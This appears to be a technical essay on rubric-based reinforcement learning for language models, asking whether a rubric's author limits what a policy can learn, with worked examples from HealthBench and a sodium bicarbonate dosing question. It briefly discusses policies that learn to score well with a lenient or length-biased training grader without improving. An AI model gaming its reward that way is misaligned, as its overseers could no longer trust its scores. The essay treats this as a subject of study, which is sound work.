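# Rubric authorship as the limit on what rubric-based reward learning can teach

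## How rubric-based training works and who does what in it

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on questions whose answers no program can mark. For each training question, someone writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. The model in training answers the question several times, a second language model scores those answers against the rubric, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The practice is recent, but *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) already describes it as becoming the default for open-ended tasks.

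### Questions without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored higher. A program can easily score an arithmetic answer by comparing it with the correct one and returning 1 or 0, and it can score code by running tests. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Medical advice has no such answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question from its medical training set that shows why. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is far too acidic), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit, 40 mEq/L, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. The dataset's reference answer, which its makers treat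 as good, contains the same calculation but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because a rapid full correction can harm the patient. A program that searched for the figure 150 would pass an answer that reached it by luck and fail one that proposed a fifth of the calculated amount without stating the number.

The rubric for this question has seven criteria. The two labeled Essential require the answer to apply the formula and to recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The three labeled Important require it to explain why only a partial correction comes first, show the steps of the calculation, and use the patient's data correctly. One is Optional. The last is a Pitfall, the dataset's label for a common mistake, which here is failing to mention the danger of overcorrection.

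All seven criteria suit this one patient, which makes the list an instance-specific rubric. A generic rubric uses the same list for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a generic rubric, with four criteria such as concision and factual correctness, and it trained a weaker model. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement and emphasizes that an evaluator can check each criterion separately and get a reproducible result.

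### One training step

The model in training goes by the name of the policy. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues it is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A step begins with a prompt, to which the policy writes 16 answers, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. A grader, here OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, then reads each answer next to the rubric and decides for every criterion $j$ whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). With $w_j$ as the weight of the criterion, the score is

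$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, with pitfalls reworded so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. For the bicarbonate question the weights add up to 5.3, and an answer that meets every criterion scores 1. An answer that uses the patient's data correctly, calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving him all of it earns 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for the data. Whether it earns another 0.7 for showing the steps depends on the grader, because under that criterion the adjusted dose should follow the steps, and this answer has no adjusted dose. A strict grader would give it 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, and a lenient one 2.4/5.3, or 0.45.

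Checking a sum is a special case of the same formula, with one criterion ("the final figure matches") and a weight of 1. The formula can also be adapted for rubrics with penalties. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) train on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where some criteria carry negative points. They divide an answer's total by only the positive points available and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, so an answer that earns every positive point and no penalty still scores 1.

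The grader can also weigh the criteria itself, instead of returning verdicts for a formula to add up. It receives the whole rubric, with labels in place of numerical weights, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. The designers don't have to choose weights, and each answer needs only one call to the grader, but the rating doesn't show which criterion lowered it. In their experiments, this method did better overall than the weighted sum, whose fixed weights they found brittle. Rezaei and colleagues also use one call per answer, but their grader returns a verdict on every criterion and the formula combines them.

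What remains is to turn scores into learning. Most of the work in this area uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The method it replaced, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group as the yardstick. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, its advantage is

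$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over all the answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the best answer and lowers it for every token in the worst. A clipping rule keeps any one update small, and the original version also penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference model, though Ye and colleagues leave that penalty out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the effect plainly: the model becomes more like the good answers in the group and less like the others.

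The general level of the scores doesn't affect the advantages. If a grader adds 0.2 to every score, the mean also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same, so a generous grader does no harm as long as it is equally generous to all the answers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) train a model to write research plans. They rely on something like this when they argue that a grader's scores may be imperfect if they point in the right direction.

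If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes for problems that either all or none of the sampled attempts solve. Similarly, when the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, a criterion that all 16 answers meet or all 16 miss adds nothing to the differences between their scores. An author can therefore write a criterion that is true and important, but training will not act on it until some sampled answer meets it.

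### Author, grader and policy

Rubric-based training involves an author, who writes the rubric before training starts, and a grader and a policy, which both operate in the training loop. The author can be a person or a model, and a rubric written by a model is called a synthetic rubric. In many experiments the three are different parties, and it is easy to lose track of which one a result is about.

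| Work | Author | What the author has in view | Grader | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Physicians | The conversation, and clinical experience | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| Gunjal and colleagues, main runs | GPT-4o or o3-mini | The prompt and a reference answer | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Gunjal and colleagues, comparison runs | Six models, from Qwen-7B-Instruct to GPT-4o | The prompt alone | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
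| Goel and colleagues | Llama-4-Maverick | A published research paper | Frozen copy of the initial policy | Qwen3-30B-A3B |

The table leaves out one kind of author, the policy itself. Chen and colleagues describe systems in which a single model writes the criteria, scores answers against them and learns from the scores. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a similar system, in which both the policy and a rubric generator are trained with GRPO. The rubrics in these systems change during training, whereas more commonly the author writes a rubric once and never revises it.

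Good instance-specific rubrics are expensive, as *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) points out, especially when experts write them. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. But rubrics are written only once, while the grader has to work at every training step. In the GRPO runs of Rezaei and colleagues, each prompt needs 80 grader calls (16 answers in each of five passes through the data), or about a million calls for their 12,519 medical prompts, even with all the criteria in one call. Ye and colleagues grade each criterion separately. With an average of 11 criteria and four answers, they need about 44 verdicts every time a prompt comes up, and in their first experiments grading took 70 to 80% of the time of each step. So designers can use a slow or expensive author, but they try to limit the time and computation used for grading.

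Rubric-based training can work with a modest grader partly because of how authors write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues instructed the models that wrote their rubrics to make every item self-contained, so that a non-expert could apply it without looking anything up. Someone who knows no medicine can check whether an answer recommends about 150 mEq, even if they can't judge whether 780 mEq is a safe dose.

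### Distillation, elicitation and privileged information

The dose in that rubric is privileged information, which the grader or a teacher sees in training and the policy does not. Rezaei and colleagues measured how much such information can help by putting the rubric into the prompt and asking the same model to answer again without further training. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on medical questions rose from 33 to 78 out of 100, and gains across four models and two subject areas ranged from 31 to 46 points. Some of the gain is unsurprising, since a model that reads the dose in the rubric can copy it.

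Distillation transfers knowledge or behaviour to a model from another source, usually a stronger model. In the standard form, which *RISED* (2026) describes, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. For example, if the teacher is given "The patient should first receive" and assigns "fluids" a probability of 60% and "oxygen" 25%, training moves the student's probabilities towards those figures. The student gets a target at every token, whereas GRPO gives it one number for a whole answer.

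Elicitation means getting a model to use more reliably what it could already do. A model that solves a certain type of equation in three of sixteen attempts evidently already has a method for it. If training raises that to fifteen, the model has become dependable but has not learned a new method. GRPO leans towards elicitation because it can only reinforce answers that the policy itself has produced, although many small steps may take the model far from where it began. But a rubric can contain facts that the policy lacks, and the scores then steer the policy towards those facts without showing it the rubric's text. It therefore takes some work to find out how much of a policy's improvement under a rubric is distillation from the rubric's author and how much is elicitation.

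Rubric-based training can improve a policy even when the grader is no better than the policy. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of their initial model as the grader, and after training, machine learning experts preferred the new model's research plans to the initial model's for 70% of the research goals. Ye and colleagues did much the same with Qwen3-32B. Its score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 0.147 to 0.446 with a frozen copy of itself as the grader, and to 0.500 when the changing policy graded its own answers. Those scores come from GPT-4.1, a held-out grader that took no part in training, which gives some protection against a policy that has only learned to score well with its training grader. The initial models could recognize better answers than they could write, and one explanation is that the rubric's author supplied what they lacked.

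## The claim that the rubric's author sets the limit

According to the authorship claim, when a policy improves under a grader no better than itself, the improvement comes from the rubric. On this view, the rubric author's knowledge, rather than the grader's ability, limits what the policy can learn.

1. Without a rubric, the grader cannot reliably rank the answers that the policy writes.
2. With the rubric, it can.
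3. Two answers get different rewards only where they differ on the rubric's criteria.
4. Therefore, whatever lifts the policy above the grader came from the rubric's author.

This argument is a reconstruction from several papers, and its conclusion goes further than theirs. Goel and colleagues argue that showing the rubric to the grader and hiding it from the policy makes checking a research plan easier than writing one, so even the untrained model can give useful scores. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) compare such a grader to "an examiner with an answer key" and write the argument's third step as an equation. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the conclusion in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They build rubrics by comparing a stronger teacher's answers with the student's, and they describe the criteria as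 a link between the teacher's knowledge and the student's gaps.

Other papers use "ceiling" and "bottleneck" in a narrower sense. Chen and colleagues call construction by experts "the quality ceiling" for benchmarks. *RubricBench* (2026) identifies the gap between human-written and model-written rubrics as the primary bottleneck for models that judge answers, but the same may not be true of models that learn from those judgments. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) suggests that even a little expert supervision can "substantially raise the ceiling on automated rubric quality". But its figures compare a fine-tuned grader, whose agreement with humans was 0.728 out of 1, with one that was not fine-tuned, which scored 0.515, so they are better evidence that graders matter. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, state that training with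 instance-specific rubrics depends on both a reliable author and a reliable grader.

### How far the premises hold

How much a rubric helps depends on the grader. Gunjal and colleagues tested graders on about 3,000 pairs of medical answers, each with one answer approved by clinicians and one deliberately made worse using a model. Graders of every size picked the approved answer more often with the rubric, and the small ones improved most. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with several graders. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the grader, the trained policy scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them. With Qwen-14B-Instruct, it scored 24.9% without rubrics and 25.0% with them.

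A much stronger grader can produce most of the improvement without a rubric. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. When a judge gave each answer a single overall score, the student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 24.2% to 62.5%. With rubric-based scores, it reached 65.0%. The authorship claim is therefore plausible only where the grader is roughly as weak as the model being trained.

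Even a good grader may struggle to tell excellent answers from good ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward needs to be accurate at exactly this level of quality, which a base model's samples rarely reach. Its rubrics therefore draw on stronger models' answers. If a rubric's author needs to see such answers, an unaided grader probably does too.

A rubric can sharpen a grader's judgment considerably. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the task is to find a number $n$ for which $n^3 + 3n^2 + 2n + 1$ is divisible by 2024. No such number exists, because the first three terms add up to $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, and adding 1 makes the total odd. One attempt found the factorization but missed the general argument, while another made up a derivation and guessed 337. A judge that gave overall scores rated them 0.70 and 0.55. With the rubric, the two attempts scored 0.77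 and 0.23.

But graders still make mistakes when given a rubric, and they make more on specialist material. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared several graders' verdicts with human verdicts on human-written criteria, using 500 expert and 500 generalist prompts. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the graders averaged 0.811 on the generalist prompts and 0.768 on the expert ones, where an expert author presumably has the most to add.

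The premise about rewards is arithmetic. Let $z_j(y)$ be the fraction of criterion $j$ that answer $y$ earns, and $\alpha_j$ the weight of that criterion divided by the total weight. Bhattarai and colleagues write the difference between the rewards of two answers $a$ and $b$ as

$$r(a) - r(b) = \sum_j \alpha_j \left[ z_j(a) - z_j(b) \right]$$

The rubric's author sets the limit on what a model can learn only if the training code adds up the scores for each criterion. A grader that reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating can rate an answer higher for a reason that isn't in any criterion.

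A grader's mistakes also enter through $z_j$, though many of them cancel out. If errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, Bhattarai and colleagues show that the variance of the total is $\tau^2 / M_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For the seven criteria of the sodium bicarbonate question, this gives 28.09/4.37, or 6.4. The error variance of the total score is less than a sixth of that on a single criterion, which helps to explain why a modest grader can be good enough. Errors that all go in the same direction, such as those caused by a preference for long answers, don't cancel. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed with one another on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, but a consistent grader can still make such errors by repeating the same mistake on every run.

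Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the rubric may only elicit good answers that the policy already sometimes produces. The improvement would still depend on the rubric, but the content of those answers would come from the policy.

### Scoring the bicarbonate answers

The bicarbonate question shows how a rubric author's knowledge can replace the grader's. The three possible answers below illustrate scoring with the training weights of Gunjal and colleagues and are not medical advice.

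| Answer | Criteria it misses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | None | 5.3/5.3 = 1.00 |
| Explains the partial correction but gives a dose other than about 150 mEq | The dose | 4.3/5.3 = 0.81 |
| Recommends the full 780 mEq | The dose, the reason for a partial correction, and the warning about overcorrection | 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 |

A strict grader would give the last answer less, but the order would stay the same.

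The grader can produce this ranking without any knowledge of dosing. Even if the grader were a model that would itself have recommended 780 mEq, training would still move the policy towards 150 mEq.

Now suppose that the policy recommends a better starting dose than the author's and explains the reasons well. Its answer still misses the dose criterion and scores 0.81. This may do no harm early in training, when the other three answers in the group might score 0.51. The answer's advantage under GRPO is then +1.73, and training makes it more likely. Later, when the other three answers recommend 150 mEq and score 1, the same answer has an advantage of −1.73, and training makes it less likely. The size of the shortfall hardly matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. An answer that scored 0.99 against three perfect ones would also get −1.73.

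The author has this power only because the rubric contains the number. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which concerns rubrics for financial research, notes that a criterion without its decisive value can't separate a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The other rubric generators in its comparison included most of the experts' criteria but left out the values. If the bicarbonate rubric asked only for "a safe initial dose", the grader would have to determine which doses are safe. A policy that recommended a better dose than the author would have chosen could then get full marks, but so could one that recommended 780 mEq, if the grader accepted it. Whether the author or the grader sets the limit therefore depends partly on how much the author writes down.

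### Score, facts and ability

The authorship claim is hard to assess partly because "what the policy can learn" may refer to its score on the rubric, the new facts it picks up, or its ability on prompts without a rubric, and the rubric's author constrains each of these differently.

If the grader applies the rubric correctly, the claim is true by construction for the score, since no answer can score above 1. But an answer with a perfect score can still be improved. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a benchmark of legal tasks on which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the quality rankings, while direct comparisons between answers reached 0.908. An expert may recognize a better legal argument without being able to break its quality down into criteria. In that case, the limit is what the author can put into words, which may be much less than what the author knows.

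For facts that are new to the policy, the author's knowledge is roughly an upper limit. Training often falls short of it because the policy has to produce a fact before training can reward it. If a fact appears in 1% of the policy's answers, a group of 16 answers will contain it about 15% of the time. At 0.01%, that drops to 0.16%. The policy can easily reach a round number such as 150 mEq by varying the dose, but it may never produce the name of an obscure drug.

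Even a fact that does come up can get lost in training. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers that earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points. Only the two answers with 4 points meet a certain one-point criterion. The average is 4.25, so both have negative advantages, and training makes them less likely, including the passages that met the criterion. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, more than 25% of the samples contained such criteria throughout training. Xia and colleagues changed the training method to make use of these criteria, along with those that no answer met, and gained an average of 3.3 points over GRPO. The same rubrics could therefore produce a better policy than GRPO had, so in this case the training method limited the result more than the rubrics did.

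A policy may also state facts that the author never wrote down. The bicarbonate rubric requires an answer to cover the risks of overcorrection but doesn't list them, so a policy that describes them in detail must draw on what it had already learned. The author's knowledge can therefore limit the policy only on facts it didn't already know.

Users of a trained model mostly care about its ability on new prompts. The argument doesn't establish a limit on that ability, because it doesn't rule out that the policy could combine what it learns from the rubrics with its existing knowledge to produce better answers than the author could. Bhattarai and colleagues expect something of the kind. They derive their rubrics from technical documents but expect what transfers to be "behavioral rather than factual", meaning habits such as precision, justifying each step and admitting uncertainty. Suppose an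 author who can't solve a physics problem rewards answers that check their units. A policy that knows more physics than the author may then solve problems it used to get wrong through carelessness.

*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) is close to a pure case of this. When the author model revises a rubric, it may count only failures that a reader could confirm from the instruction and the answer alone. A contradiction counts, but a wrong historical date doesn't, because spotting it takes outside knowledge. Criteria written under this rule can contain almost no facts about the world. A policy that improves under them has probably learned to use its existing knowledge more carefully.

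### Ways for a policy to pass its author

The most familiar objection is that judging is easier than producing. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less skill than solving one, and a model may recognize a better answer that it would rarely write. To the extent that it can do so without a rubric, its grading doesn't depend on the rubric's author. Goel and colleagues attribute the gap between judging and producing in their system to the rubric. Both effects could occur in the same training run, and an experiment has to change the author and the grader separately to distinguish them.

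*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) compared rubric authors for agents that delegate parts of a task. The policy succeeded 72.26% of the time when it wrote a new rubric for each subtask and graded its own attempts. The success rate was 71.41% when Kimi, a frontier model, wrote the rubrics and the policy still graded, and 73.10% when Kimi did both. The paper reports that the gap between the policy's own evaluation and Kimi's is within the variation between runs, so the stronger author made no measurable difference.

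Its criteria did matter, however, since success fell to 67.77% when the policy used one general rubric for every subtask. This is evidence against the authorship claim, but it comes from a kind of work where the rubric may not need to supply missing facts. If success depends mostly on doing the steps properly, a frontier model may add little as an author. We can't infer from this result what would happen with a medical dose the policy has never encountered.

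Rubric authors can also describe a property that they couldn't achieve themselves. In an example from Goel and colleagues, the task is to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools for language models. One criterion requires full automation, and another requires the system to decide when to stop making changes. Writing these requirements is much easier than designing a system that meets them. So the author's own ability to do the task can't be the limit, although the author still has to know what a good solution would be like. But the grader must now judge whether a proposed design would work, which takes much more skill than looking for 150 mEq.

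A less able author may even write more useful criteria if it has more information. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter author, which sees the answers it has to distinguish, with a 235-billion-parameter author, which sees only the prompt. Training with the smaller author's rubrics produced the better policy on four benchmarks of open-ended tasks. The comparison changes several things at once, so it can't show that an author's knowledge is unimportant. But an author that sees the answers can choose criteria on which the answers differ, and only those criteria affect the reward.

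Researchers knew before rubric-based training that a student model can do better than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With an extra term in the training objective that allowed GPT-4 to keep its own confident predictions, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar and colleagues, 2024) gave a theoretical account for simpler models, in which the student's gain over its supervisor corresponds to how far the student departs from the supervisor's labels. The comparison with rubrics is less encouraging than it looks, because GRPO penalizes departures from the rubric whenever other answers in the group follow it. In the bicarbonate example, training would steadily push the policy toward the author's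 dose.

Pooling many authors is more promising. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move. Different players make different mistakes, so the most probable move works like a majority vote. The effect depended on diverse data, and a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not show it. A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), added cases in which each expert knows a different area and the model combines their knowledge.

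The 262 physicians behind HealthBench fit these later cases quite well. No physician knows every specialty, so a policy that learned from all their criteria could have broader knowledge than any one of them without exceeding what they know together. The majority vote is harder to reproduce because it needs several authors for the same question, with errors that differ.

Hong and colleagues do something similar with one teacher, putting four of its answers to each question into the rubric. This broader coverage mattered more than any other design choice they tested. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher, the student's average on four maths tests rose from 15.6% to 45.9%, compared with the teacher's 56.5%. The student closed about three quarters of the gap but stayed below its teacher on every test. This fits the claim that the rubric's author sets the limit, but the teacher was also the grader,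 so the result fits a limit set by the grader equally well.

### Telling distillation from elicitation

The simplest check is to sample the policy many times before training. Suppose training leads it to recommend about 150 mEq. If 30 of 1,000 earlier answers made the same recommendation, elicitation could explain the change. If none did, the rubric's author is the more likely source. But zero in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and at that rate about one in every 21 groups of 16 answers would contain the recommendation. Training might therefore find and reinforce it over several passes through the data.

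A planted fact would give a clearer answer. Researchers could write a question about an invented substance and train two policies, each on a rubric with a different arbitrary value for the answer. If each policy learns the value from its own rubric, the information must have come from the author. Habits such as showing the calculation should appear in both policies. The same comparison works with real rubrics if one version includes the decisive values, the other omits them, and the grader stays the same. The extra gain from the version with the values shows how much the author's facts contributed.

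Testing the policy on new prompts could also help show whether training mainly transfers facts from the rubrics or teaches the policy to use its existing knowledge more carefully. Some prompts could depend on facts that appeared in the training rubrics, and others, equally hard, on facts that did not. If training mainly transfers facts, the policy should improve on the first set and hardly at all on the second. If it mainly teaches more careful use of knowledge, the policy should improve on both.

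Researchers can also pass the author's text on more directly and see whether the student does as well. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a student learned to match a teacher's predictions on the student's own answers, and it learned more when the teacher could see the rubric. With that teacher, it scored 0.618 on the benchmark ResearchQA, while a student that imitated answers written by such a teacher scored 0.555. But it levelled off well below the teacher, and on all three benchmarks it stayed below a policy trained directly with rubric-based reinforcement learning. Both methods used the rubric, so reinforcement learning must have contributed something besides the author's text. It may have elicited more of what the student could already do. *OPD Before RL* offers a simpler explanation: distillation trains the student to copy the teacher, while reinforcement learning trains it to raise the score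 directly.

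## Physicians' rubrics with the model as its own grader

If a rubric can supply knowledge that the grader lacks, the effect should be easiest to see when experts write the rubrics and the model being trained grades its own answers. Ye and colleagues tried this with HealthBench, and their model's score on the hardest conversations more than tripled, though it is less clear how much of that gain came from medical knowledge.

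### HealthBench and its graders

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025. In each of its 5,000 conversations, a lay user or a health professional consults a model, and the model under test writes the next reply. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading that reply, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of the user's context, communication quality and adherence to instructions. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that even the best models of the time handled badly.

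OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. To check it, physicians graded 29,511 model answers against 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across conversations. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, the average of the grader's scores for identifying criteria that physicians marked as met and those they marked as not met, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from an independent rerun on 3,000 of the answers.

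Physicians don't agree perfectly with one another either. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, shares 52 conversations with this test. On those, the agreement scores were 0.728 between physicians and 0.667 to 0.674 between model graders and physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that exactly two physicians graded the answer in 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements are ties.

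This check does not cover most criteria, because they apply to only one conversation. When *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria were of this kind.

Medical expertise also doesn't guarantee a well-constructed rubric. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no reasons why some points should count for more than others. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 conversations, and found that many criteria bundle several requirements. Splitting those criteria and regrading the same answers changed scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations, but the ranking of the six models stayed the same.

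### Training on the physicians' criteria

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside HealthBench Hard and tested it on the 1,000 in HealthBench Hard. Training ran for ten passes through the data, or about 1,250 steps. Either a frozen copy of the original model or the model being trained graded responses during training, and GPT-4.1 graded the final test.

| Model | Grader during training | HealthBench Hard |
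|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | None | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Frozen copy | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Itself, temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Itself, temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |
| OpenAI o3 | Not applicable | 0.32 |
| GPT-5, as OpenAI reported | Not applicable | 0.462 |

The temperature controls how random the grader's output is. It had almost no effect on the original model's agreement with physicians, which stayed between 0.668 and 0.671 at every setting tested. The gap between the two self-graded runs may therefore be mostly chance. Both runs beat the frozen grader by about three to four times that gap, so self-grading probably helped a little.

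Training with the frozen grader made the model far better at answering, but its agreement with physicians when grading rose only from 0.670 to 0.675. This fits the authorship claim, since the grader was mediocre throughout and the physicians' criteria were the only expert input. But Ye and colleagues didn't train a model that graded itself without rubrics, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain depended on the physicians.

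They tested what happens when the grader improves by training models to reproduce 1,000 example verdicts from GPT-4.1. This training alone raised Qwen3-32B's agreement with physicians to 0.684 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.627 to 0.651. They then mixed these examples into the rubric-based training. Qwen3-8B's score on HealthBench Hard, with Qwen3-32B as the grader, rose from 0.354 to 0.380, while Qwen3-32B's own score fell.

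So better grading may still have helped the small model. For the large one, the authorship claim would predict that a better grader adds little. Ye and colleagues similarly think the large model's grading was already good enough, but they also suspect that learning two tasks at once interfered. We therefore can't tell from the drop what a better grader would have done by itself.

HealthBench also supplies an ideal answer for most conversations, so a model can be trained directly on those answers. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to reproduce them, its score on HealthBench Hard fell from 0.1988 to 0.0004. These figures don't belong in the table above because Kimi-K2, a large open model, graded this test and Qwen3-32B answered without its reasoning mode. A score so close to zero means that the model's answers earned almost no points or lost the points they earned to penalties.

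Ye and colleagues blame the lack of written-out reasoning in the ideal answers. Fine-tuning on written answers can work, though. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company NAVER fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B on 50,000 answers by another model, Kimi-K3, which raised its score on HealthBench Hard by 7.55 points out of 100. Rubric-based training then added another 12.47 points. Evidently, whether an author's knowledge is useful can depend on the form it takes, even for the same model and the same prompts.

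Ye and colleagues generated 4,000 synthetic prompts with rubrics in the style of HealthBench, but training on them improved the model less than training on the physicians' data. They attribute the difference to data quality. Both the prompts and the rubrics had changed, so the rubrics' author may not be responsible, and a fair comparison of rubric authors would need to use the same prompts.

### One set of answers, three scores

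The untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.147 on HealthBench Hard when GPT-4.1 graded it, 0.250 when Kimi-K2 did, and 0.288 when it graded itself. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the weaker graders' mistakes. On a hard test, mistakes mostly raise the score.

To see why, suppose that all criteria carry positive points, that an answer deserves a score of $s$, and that the grader gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$. The expected score is then

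$$s' = s(1-e) + (1-s)e = e + (1-2e)s$$

When $s$ is 0.147, the answer misses most of the available points, so the grader has many more chances to give a point wrongly than to withhold one wrongly. An error rate of 15% would raise the score from 0.147 to 0.253, and one of 20% would raise it to 0.288. These rates are only illustrative, because real rubrics also contain penalties and GPT-4.1 makes its own mistakes, but overlooking a penalty also raises the score.

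Such a grader can still train a model, because GRPO removes both the added $e$ and the factor $(1-2e)$ when it compares answers within a group. It does not remove mistakes that favor a certain kind of answer, such as long answers, in which a lenient grader finds more to accept.

### Medical knowledge or these physicians' preferences

Ye and colleagues found large improvements in completeness and context awareness. One of their examples shows how a model can earn such points without learning any medicine. A French speaker with no doctor nearby asks whether tetanus boosters are due every five years or every ten. Both the original and the trained model answer that ten is the general rule and that five applies after a dirty wound. The rubric gives 8 points for finding out where the user lives, since recommendations vary, and deducts 6 for giving the five-year rule without naming the country it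 applies to. The original answer scored −6 out of 8, while the trained model's answer, which ends by asking for the user's country or city, scored the full 8.

The example also shows how much authority the physician has. According to the note attached to the penalty, every new dirty wound in the United States calls for another booster, no matter how recent the last one was. The trained model's answer cites the CDC, the US public health agency, among its sources for the five-year rule. Whichever is correct, the grader is given the physician's version when it awards the points.

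NAVER's results show a similar pattern. On HealthBench Hard, its finished model, KMed-31B, improved on the original by 27 points in context awareness and 24 in completeness, but by only 9 in accuracy. The habit of asking for missing information carries over to any conversation, while a fact about a condition helps only when that condition comes up again.

Medical exams are a better test of knowledge, and rubric-based training has done little to improve scores on them. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on rubrics written by other models. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 6.30 to 38.98 out of 100, again with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Its score on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from licensing and specialty exams, rose only from 16.57 to 16.98. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, the same method raised the HealthBench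 Hard score of Qwen3-32B, the model that Ye and colleagues used, from 9.46 to 33.17 but lowered its MedXpertQA score from 22.41 to 17.55.

Zhu and colleagues got a stranger result when they used one rubric author at a time. Qwen3-4B scored 23.99 on HealthBench Hard after training on rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored only 10.62 when it answered the questions itself. Claude still had more medical knowledge, scoring 37.18 on MedXpertQA compared with 14.29 for the trained Qwen3-4B. HealthBench Hard must therefore depend heavily on how a model composes its answers, and Claude could apparently describe a good answer better than it could write one unprompted.

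Physicians may pass on more facts through their rubrics than these models did. Ye and colleagues tested their model only on HealthBench, so there is no exam score to test this against.

Another weakness of their test is that the 262 physicians who wrote the training rubrics also wrote the test, contributing about 185 criteria each on average. A model could learn what this group likes, such as replies that ask for missing details, and score well on new conversations even if other physicians would prefer a shorter and more direct reply. The same criterion may even appear in both training and the test, since the consensus criteria recur across conversations. Testing on harder conversations doesn't solve this.

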